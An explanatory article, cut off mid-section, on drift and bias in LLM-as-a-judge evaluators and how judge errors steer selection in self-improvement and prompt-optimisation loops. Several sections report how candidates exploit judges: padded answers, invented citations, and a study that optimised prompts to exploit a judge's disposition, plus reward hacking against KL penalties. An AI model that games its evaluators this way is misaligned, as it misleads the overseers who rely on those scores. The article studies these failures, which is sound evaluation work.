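# Evaluator drift in automated judging: how biased or changing judges alter which AI candidates are selected and kept

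## What is an automated judge, and what does it mean for one to drift?

An automated judge is a program, today usually a large language model, that scores or compares the output of other programs. A developer gives the model a question, one or more answers and written instructions about what counts as good, and the model returns a score or picks a winner. This is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge". It caught on because much of what language models write (advice, summaries, essays, research plans) has no answer key for a simple program to check against, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the approach. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

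Developers also use these scores to decide which candidates to keep. A candidate is whatever is being judged, which may be an answer, a prompt, a piece of code or a whole model, and a low score can get it permanently discarded. It therefore matters if a judge's scores mean something different in June than they did in January. This change is called judge drift, or evaluator drift.

### How a judge produces a score

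*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), represents a judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge model, C₁ to Cₙ are the candidates it receives in one call, and R is the result. Judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two, and listwise with more. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

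A pointwise prompt can be very short. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the model to act as an expert evaluator, rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and write out its reasoning before giving an integer score. *UPA* (2026), a method that searches for better prompts, uses a pairwise prompt. Its judge receives a question, a list of requirements and two responses, A and B, and must choose one of five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The prompt also warns the judge not to favour the first response blindly, because judges often do.

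Comparing every pair of candidates soon becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows from 6 for four candidates to 780 for forty. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per candidate, but it can miss small differences. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed, which is an early mention of drift.

Some automated judges receive a correct answer to compare against. A judge that doesn't is called a reference-free judge, and it has to supply the standard itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is old. But when the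 researchers asked GPT-4 separately, it could solve some of the problems it had misjudged, so the wrong answers had misled it.

Many judges now work from a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual arrangement. Each question comes with its own criteria, and each criterion has a weight. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns True or False. A program then computes

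score = (sum of the weights of all criteria marked True) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Say a medical question has three criteria: the answer tells the patient to see a doctor within a day (weight 5), it asks about other medication (weight 3), and it recommends a harmful dose (weight −4). An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 5/8, or 0.625. If it also recommends the harmful dose, it scores 1/8, or 0.125. One wrong True or False from the judge can therefore change a candidate's score by a large amount.

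### One round of a selection loop

A selection loop generates candidates, scores them, keeps some and builds the next round on those it kept. Imagine a developer who wants a better prompt for a model that answers law exam questions. The current prompt averages 0.56 with the judge. An agent (a language model that works through a task in steps) looks at the answers that scored badly and writes four new versions of the prompt:

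- version 1 asks for a fixed outline, and averages 0.58;
- version 2 forbids any fact that the question does not mention, and averages 0.55;
- version 3 asks for more citations, and averages 0.61;
- version 4 asks for shorter answers, and averages 0.52.

To get those averages, the law model answers the same set of questions under each version, and the judge scores the answers without seeing the prompts. Version 3 wins, and the program discards the other three. In the next round the agent writes four variations on version 3, so all of them start from a request for more citations. This helps if the citations improved the answers, but if the judge simply overrates citations, the new versions build on its error.

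In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a real loop of this kind for six rounds on Swiss law exam questions. They used 60 questions to find weaknesses and 240 to choose between prompts. With four sampled answers per question, each candidate's average came from 960 judged answers, and only the prompt with the highest average went forward. They ran the loop once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. The judge influenced what the optimiser wrote as well as which prompts survived, as the strict judge's feedback led to prompts full of restrictions, while the lenient judge's led to flexible outlines.

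*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes the loop in evolutionary terms, with the proposer supplying variation and the evaluators, acceptance gates and memory supplying selection. Selection pressure is the loop's tendency to make a trait more common because the judge scores it higher.

### Where judges select

The shortest-lived use of a judge is best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates for one task and keeps the one with the highest score. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tests judges on this with sets of sampled responses, and *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does so with whole runs of a research agent. Only the order within each set matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a small example in which the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice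 is effectively random and the expected quality falls to about 0.74. The same judge can still look accurate over a whole dataset, because its scores separate easy questions from hard ones.

A bad pick in best-of-n spoils one answer, but a bad prompt, skill or program can affect later tasks for as long as it is kept. A skill library is a store of written procedures that an agent consults when it works. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), the agent updates its library after each task using the judge's score and rubric breakdown. In *SkillBrew* (2026), a language model compares runs with and without a skill and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove it, and removal is irreversible. *Beyond Gain* (2026) examines when a public skill library should retire an entry, and calls for evidence that an LLM judge is valid and reliable before anyone acts on the judge's verdicts.

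Program evolution works much like the prompt loop, except that the model rewrites code. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) groups it with the other self-improvement methods because they all use a finite evaluation to decide what to keep. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls the pattern "evaluate-and-select" and notes that the selection rule can preserve whole lineages or weigh novelty and cost instead of keeping only the top scorer. For code, the evaluator is often a test suite. Where no adequate test exists, a language model can judge instead. In one arm of the experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), for example, a separate, stronger model reads each change that an agent makes to its files and accepts or rejects it.

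Judges also supply rewards for training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model writes eight answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This builds the judge's preferences into the model's weights, even though no single answer is chosen as the winner.

Leaderboards and release decisions affect what other people build and use. The 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, a long-running shared evaluation of search systems, used an LLM judge named Umbrela. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela to reorder the competing systems' results and then to grade the reordered results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) note that model rankings, deployment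 decisions and red-teaming reports (accounts of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) rely on safety judges' verdicts.

### Noise, bias and drift

Judges make several kinds of error, and the remedies differ. Suppose experts have scored five answers to one question, and three judges then each score the same answers on two occasions. Answers B and D are long, and answers C and E contain citations. The numbers are invented.

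| Answer | Experts | Noisy judge, runs 1 and 2 | Biased judge, runs 1 and 2 | Drifting judge, January and June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| B (long) | 7 | 8, 6 | 9, 9 | 7, 7 |
| C (citations) | 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 9 |
| D (long) | 5 | 4, 6 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| E (citations) | 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 7 |

Judge noise is random error that varies between repeated judgments of the same candidate. The noisy judge picks B on one run and A on the next, but its average score for each answer across the two runs equals the experts' score. Judge bias is systematic error that favours some candidates for reasons other than quality. The biased judge adds two points for length every time, so it always picks B, and repeating the run doesn't reveal the mistake. The drifting judge agrees with the experts in January, but by June it adds three points for citations and picks C. A developer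 who had measured the fixed length bias could subtract it, but a correction based on the drifting judge's January scores would not remove the points it adds for citations in June.

Researchers measure noise by repeating the call. Zhang and colleagues judged each answer on each criterion five times. Weng and colleagues ran the same prompt three times with the model's randomness setting at zero, to get a baseline level of disagreement for comparison with other changes. Repetition does little to reduce systematic errors, though. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took a majority vote over five calls to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the calls tended to make the same mistakes.

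Some loops accept every candidate above a pass mark, and two error rates matter for them. The false-pass rate is the share of bad candidates that the judge accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of good candidates that it rejects. With a pass mark of 7, the experts' scores make A and B good and the others bad. In January the drifting judge makes no errors. In June it also accepts C and E, two of the three bad answers, so its false-pass rate is 67%. If it had instead become two points harsher on every answer, it would still rank them correctly and pick A in best-of-n, but it would reject both good answers, a false-fail rate of 100%. The harm from a given drift therefore depends on how the loop uses the score.

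Papers often report the complements of these rates: the true-positive rate is one minus the false-fail rate, and the true-negative rate is one minus the false-pass rate. It is worth looking at both, because they can move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues had judges give the verdict before the written critique, instead of after it, the true-positive rate rose and the true-negative rate fell. In other words the judges rejected fewer good answers and accepted more bad ones. (The correct labels in that study came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so the rates measure distance from those models and not from people.)

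### Four sources of drift

The relation between a judge's scores and the intended standard can change in four ways:

- Somebody replaces the judge model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored a frozen set of research proposals with two successive versions of the model Mistral-Small, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed.
- Somebody edits the judge's instructions. When Weng and colleagues swapped a strict safety policy for a lenient one that covered the same risks, between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge.
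- The candidates change while the judge stays fixed. Dietz and colleagues warn that researchers often check a judge against older search systems and then trust it on new ones that work quite differently.
- The judge changes through training or evolution alongside its candidates. In a method called meta-rewarding, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, a model judges the quality of its own judgments, and the results become training data for its judging.

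Authors disagree about which of these to call "judge drift". In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) apply the term to a fixed judge that loses agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite case, in which the judge itself changes, perhaps through a silent version update or a new scoring prompt. Li calls a change in the product under evaluation "system drift". If a chatbot starts producing a new style of answer and an unchanged judge misgrades it, Kleinkop and colleagues would call that judge drift, but Li would not. Li's detector would also miss the problem, because the detector works by rescoring a fixed set of old answers with human labels. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses "evaluator drift" for cases where evaluators evolve along with the systems they assess,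 so that a changed score might come from the system, the criteria or the test conditions.

From here on, judge drift means any change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the intended standard, whatever the cause. The loop will keep the wrong candidates whether the judge or the candidates changed, although the fix will differ. A change in scores alone is not drift. If a chatbot's answers get worse and its scores fall to match, the judge is working properly.

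## How do a judge's errors become selection pressure?

A judging error affects later rounds only through what the chosen candidate passes on. If a judge overrates a prompt by chance, the next round starts from a slightly worse prompt, but the new prompts don't inherit the lucky score. A bias towards citations does carry over, as in the law exam example, because the new prompts build on a winning prompt that asks for citations. A simple model shows how large this effect is and what it depends on.

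### The model

Write a candidate's score as

s = q + b·x + e

where q is its quality by the intended standard, x is a trait that has nothing to do with quality (the number of citations, say), b is the number of points the judge adds per unit of x, and e is noise. Assume that q, x and e vary independently across candidates and that each follows a normal distribution. The variance of the scores is then

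var(s) = var(q) + b²·var(x) + var(e).

The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean. Call that number i(n). It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. The best-of-n winner therefore leads the average score by i(n)·sd(s), and q, b·x and e each contribute to that lead in proportion to their share of the variance. This gives

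- expected gain in q = i(n)·var(q) ÷ sd(s)
- expected gain in x = i(n)·b·var(x) ÷ sd(s)

Researchers on genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by repeated selection, studied selection pressure long before language models. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, uses "selection intensity" to mean the rise in a population's average fitness after selection. One way to select is a tournament, in which the fittest of a few candidates wins. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, predicted how selection pressure grows with tournament size. Best-of-n is a tournament among n candidates, with a judge's score as the fitness.

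Suppose all three variances are 1, b is 1, and the highest-scoring of four candidates is selected. The standard deviation of the scores is √3, or 1.73, so the winner scores 1.78 above average. Quality, the irrelevant trait, and luck each account for 0.59 of that. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | Gain in quality | Gain in the irrelevant trait |
|---|---|---|
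| Best of 4, all variances 1, b = 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| No bias (b = 0) | 0.73 | 0 |
| No noise | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 candidates instead of 4 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Candidates closer in quality, var(q) = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Removing the noise, for instance by averaging many calls to the judge, speeds up selection for quality and for citations by the same factor, and so does generating more candidates. Neither changes the ratio of the citation gain to the quality gain, which is b·var(x) ÷ var(q).

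The ratio does change with how much the candidates differ in quality. When var(q) falls to 0.25, the winner gains four times as much of the irrelevant trait as of quality, although the judge is no more biased than before. Variance in quality is likely to fall in a working loop, because the early rounds discard the bad candidates and the later ones compare small variations on an already good one. The same bias can therefore decide most of the late choices even if it hardly mattered at the start.

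In the cases so far, quality rises more slowly than it should, but it can also fall if the favoured trait tends to go with worse work. The gain in quality then depends on var(q) + b·cov(q, x) instead of var(q) alone, so a large enough negative covariance makes quality fall. With b = 2 and a covariance of −0.6 (all variances still 1), each best-of-4 choice lowers quality by about 0.11 and raises x by about 0.76.

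### What the next round inherits

The step from one round to the next has a standard description in evolutionary biology, which George Price derived. The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait z between generations:

change in average z = cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w·Δz) ÷ w̄

Here w is the number of descendants a candidate has, w̄ is the average of w, E is the average over all candidates, and Δz is the difference between a candidate's trait and the average trait of its descendants. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures how the trait changes in copying.

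When every prompt in the next round is rewritten from a single winner, both terms are easy to calculate. Suppose the winning prompt requires five citations and the three losers require one each, for an average of two. The selection term is the winner's value minus that average, or +3. If the agent that rewrites the prompt tends to drop one citation, the copying term is −1, and the next round averages four citations. The agent's habits can oppose the judge's bias or add to it.

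The Price equation holds for any distribution because it is a mathematical identity. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it from natural selection to learning algorithms.

Plant and animal breeders use a narrower formula, the breeder's equation, R = h²·S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, h² (the heritability) is the share of the variation that is heritable, and R is how far the offspring exceed the old average. In the best-of-4 illustration, S is the winner's lead of 1.78 points. If the next round inherits q and x fully and the noise is drawn anew, h² is 2/3 and R is 1.19. The developer sees the average score rise by 1.19 but can't tell from the score curve that only half of the gain is quality.

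### Five rounds

If the illustration is repeated for five rounds, an agent writes four new candidates around the last winner each time, and these vary as much as the previous four did. A constant bias moves x by 0.59 per round, or about 3.0 in total. Quality also rises by about 3.0, but it would have risen by 3.6 without the bias.

If the sign of the bias is random in each round, so that the judge sometimes rewards citations and sometimes penalises them, the expected change in x is zero. The pushes partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of √5 × 0.59, or about 1.3, after five rounds. The effect of a constant bias grows with the number of rounds, but that of a random bias grows only with its square root. After a hundred rounds, a constant bias would shift x by 59, while a random one would leave a standard deviation of 5.9.

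Those figures average out the luck in which candidate wins. In a single run, that luck adds a spread of about 2.0 over five rounds, whichever kind of bias the judge has. So one run could show little movement in x even under a constant bias, and an experimenter would need several runs to tell the cases apart.

The illustration shows how a steady error accumulates, but it relies on many simplifying assumptions and isn't a forecast for any particular loop. Real candidates may become more alike with each round, pass on their traits only in part, or reach a limit, such as the number of citations a legal answer can hold. The judge's bias may also level off, and quality and the irrelevant trait are rarely independent.

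### Why the winner's score is too high

In the best-of-4 illustration, the winner scored 1.78 above average but was only 0.59 better than average. Bias causes part of this gap, but some would remain without it, because choosing the highest score also favours candidates whose noise happened to be positive. This is the winner's curse, and its general version, which covers any choice among estimates, is called the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

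When three options have equal true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their original paper and found that the average gap is 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option then wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average gap is 0.07. The gap is therefore largest among similar candidates, where bias also does the most damage.

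Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when error makes up more of the spread. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a later commentary on their paper, describes the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the illustration, quality makes up a third of the variance, so the winner's lead of 1.78 should be cut to a third, which gives the real improvement of 0.59. A developer who estimated the error only by repeating the judge's calls would measure the noise but miss the bias. They would cut the lead only to two thirds, or 1.19, and still expect twice the real improvement.

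Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which candidate wins, but it can change whether the winner scores high enough to replace the current version, or whether an entry scores low enough to be retired. If scores based on fewer tests are shrunk more, the winner can change too.

Noise can also influence selection if some candidates' scores vary more than others'. Goschin, Littman and Ackley proved in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* that, for an idealised infinite population, the selection rule determines what noisy selection optimises. It optimises expected fitness if candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores, but order statistics, meaning high positions in the ranking of noisy scores, if only the top scorers survive. A candidate with variable scores can then rank highly despite a poor average. Suppose three answers always score 6 while a fourth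 averages 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The fourth has the lowest average but gets the top score about 40% of the time.

### Rare, very large errors

The normal model makes huge errors almost impossible because its tail falls off very fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, strong selection can stop working altogether.

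Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is an independent error. They study how the average V of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, average utility rises without limit. If X is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, average utility falls back to that of an unselected candidate. This happens because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high utility plus a moderate error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

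They also prove that a common safeguard can fail. Training from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. When reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty by very occasionally producing a wildly overrated output.

A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can only make errors of limited size, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A milder version can still occur at the top of the scale. If a judge gives a 10 to one answer in a hundred regardless of quality, and no correctly judged answer gets above 9, best-of-4 picks a misjudged answer about 4% of the time. Best-of-100 picks one 63% of the time and best-of-1,000 almost always, so the largest search returns an answer of average quality.

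To study whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two small open reward models, which are trained to output a score, to rate 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but found no reward large enough to cause the catastrophic case. These results are mildly reassuring, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the spread of scores, not errors, and did not test prompted LLM judges.

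The independence assumption worries me less in the theorem itself than when the theorem is applied, because Kwa and colleagues think the assumption does not hold in practice. They give an example in which even light-tailed errors make selection fail.

In their example, utility follows a normal distribution and the judge's errors average zero at every level of utility, but its scores are erratic for ordinary candidates and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary candidates that the judge happened to overrate, and as the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected candidates returns to zero, the population average. Training candidates to exploit a judge can also make its errors depend on candidate quality.

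### How much of the possible gain real judges recover

The model also gives a simple test for real judges. Selection by a perfect judge would gain i(n)·sd(q), and selection by an actual judge gains i(n)·var(q) ÷ sd(s). The ratio of the actual gain to the perfect judge's gain is sd(q) ÷ sd(s), which under these assumptions is the correlation between quality and score among the competing candidates. In the best-of-4 illustration this correlation is 0.58, so the judge achieves 58% of the available improvement.

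Eddie Landesberg derives the same result in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* and calls the captured share "recovery". Recovery is zero if the judge does no better than a random pick and 100% if it always finds the best candidate. His main benchmark has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt has four comparable answers from Llama models: two from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger model. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and stored reference scores determined which answer counted as best.

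The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), so much of the overall agreement came from telling easy prompts from hard ones. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks.

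The normal model predicts a recovery of 27% from the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg attributes the remaining gap mainly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were tied.

He also tested five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
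| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, which is good support for the simple formula. But the judges differ enormously, so the 21% figure does not apply to LLM judges in general.

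It is also unclear which judge produced that 21%. Landesberg names GPT-5, with its randomness setting at zero. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe what appears to be the same data, with the same five Llama configurations (the fifth writes deliberately bad answers). But they report that GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, that the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and that GPT-5 did not offer a setting of zero. In a 40-prompt pilot in the later paper, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with ordinary scoring. The 21% may therefore come from comparing a small judge with a larger one rather than with people. A separate test on 512 sets of mathematics answers avoids this problem because it uses the correctness of each answer as the reference. Recovery was 30%, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.30.

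The benchmark also supports the point about similar candidates. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. These figures rose because the bad answers were easy to avoid, not because the judge had improved. A developer who validated a judge on such a mixture would overestimate how well it chooses between close variations.

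Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because any adjustment that keeps their order also keeps the same winner. Across the five judges, this kind of calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Judging each answer five times and averaging the scores helped a little. On 500 prompts, this cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%.

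In a separate best-of-2 test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly had a much larger effect. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, the direct comparison chose that answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored equally.

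The 61.2% can be fairly compared only with the other method's result on the same pairs. It isn't comparable with the 21.0% from the main benchmark, even though the best-of-2 baseline of 21.1% is almost identical to that figure. Choosing between two answers is easier than finding the best of four, and the possible gain is smaller (0.56 standard deviations against 1.03 in the normal model). The 7,000 pairs also include 500 in which one answer is deliberately bad, and the judge got nearly all of those right.

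In best-of-4, direct comparison lost its advantage over separate scoring when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs of answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scores. In the 40-prompt pilot, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with direct comparison and 79.8% with separate scores. A looser analysis of the main data favoured direct comparison, 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons.

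All of these tests involve a single choice, and most compare answers from different models or prompts. A selection loop more often compares several attempts by one generator. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 served as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off, but this test is the closest of his to the choices a loop makes in every round.

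## What biases do current judges have, and how large are they?

In the model above, b is the number of points a judge adds for a trait unrelated to quality. Researchers estimate such biases by varying the trait while keeping quality as constant as they can. This is easy when the trait is the order in which two answers appear, but much harder when it is authorship, because a judge model's own answers may really be better.

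### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two answers should give the same verdict whichever comes first, so researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tests 21 judges from nine providers this way on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that human experts had judged. It measures position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. At 0.192, answers in one of the two positions win 69% of the time. Newer and larger models tended to have less bias, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) had much more than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004).

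The order of answers can change a judge's verdicts even when its overall bias towards one position is near zero, because it may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, and the two cancel out. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 87.4% of 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena.

The order in which answers are shown usually matters more when the comparison is hard. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for this effect, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The share rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yang and colleagues found that order changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for several MiniMax models.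 Across their eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to be less sensitive to order (a correlation of −0.96), but that result comes from a single dataset.

Position bias helps whichever candidate the program puts in the favoured position. If a loop always shows the current version first and the judge favours first place, new versions are less likely to replace it. Random ordering removes this advantage. Candidates don't pass on their position to the next round, so the effect can't build up in them the way citations can when a judge favours them.

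### Length, formatting and citations

Norman and colleagues also measured the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length matters much less than it did in 2023. However, they used a single pairwise prompt and warn against generalising. The values are surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge might somewhat prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful material. The correlation also can't distinguish a preference for padding from a preference for fuller answers.

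Yang and colleagues tested length bias more directly by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding. They measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. These figures are on a different scale from the correlation above, so they aren't directly comparable with it, but they suggest that some judges still favor padded answers.

Yin and colleagues made the tests harder by pairing an attractive wrong answer with a correct one. For the three traits below other than length, another language model rewrote both answers, adding the trait to the wrong one and making the right one plain or hesitant. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose correctly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

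| Trait that favours the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Assertive phrasing | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations and institutions | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Invented citations misled the judges by far the most. Some of the misses may be ordinary factual mistakes, because these scores don't measure how often the judges would have erred on the unaltered pairs. Still, every judge did much better on formatting and assertive phrasing than on citations, even though the phrasing and citation questions came from the same test of common misconceptions.

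These biases favour candidates that are padded, polished or full of references, and a generator can easily reproduce all of those traits. A prompt that demands citations, like the winning prompt in the law exam example, would make the generator add them to every answer, whether or not the sources exist.

### The judge's own answers

The simplest test of self-preference counts how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. The main objection is that a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better, so several studies add a separate measure of quality.

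*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measures self-preference against existing human verdicts on pairs of answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments. After this correction, the high scores that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers seemed to reflect their quality more than bias. All the models still showed some self-preference, but the larger ones showed less.

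Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers of roughly equal quality. Their method has four steps:

- Each model answers the same 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which take no other part, score every answer from 0 to 10.
- Two answers to a question count as equal if their average scores are within 0.25 points.
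- Each model judges its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers count the pairs in which it picks its own answer both times.
- They subtract a baseline, which is how often the model picks a designated answer both times when neither answer is its own.

Of 20 models tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of +0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229.

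Only 13 of those models could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference was obvious. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear link between self-preference and the quality of a model's answers. This seems to conflict with the result about larger models in *Beyond the Surface*, possibly because *Beyond the Surface* varied size within one family, Qwen2.5, while the later study compared models from many companies.

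The equal-quality design weakens, but doesn't remove, the objection that models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point window within which answers counted as equal. With this much error, a strong model's answer that ties with a weak model's is probably the better one, just as a winner's measured lead probably overstates its real lead. Some of the positive self-preference in strong models may therefore reflect better answers. Such a quality difference can't easily explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers also scored well.

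The baseline is meant to remove general preferences for length or style, but its published definition can't do that. Suppose a judge likes bullet points and always picks answer P, which has them, over answer Q, which doesn't. The definition counts the pair twice, once with P as the designated answer and once with Q, so the judge scores one out of two whichever answer it prefers. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for order effects, but LongCat's +0.307 could still reflect a preference for LongCat's writing style.

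A related test also gives some reason to suspect style more than authorship. Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review earlier verdicts and told it either that they were its own or that another model had made them. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. (The test concerned verdicts, though, and a judge might treat its own answers differently.)

The distinction often matters little for selection, since candidates written in the judge's style gain either way. If one model writes all the candidates, they share the advantage, so it doesn't affect which one is selected. The risk is greater when several models compete and one of them is also the judge. Judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 would instead disadvantage their own answers.

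### Answers from related models

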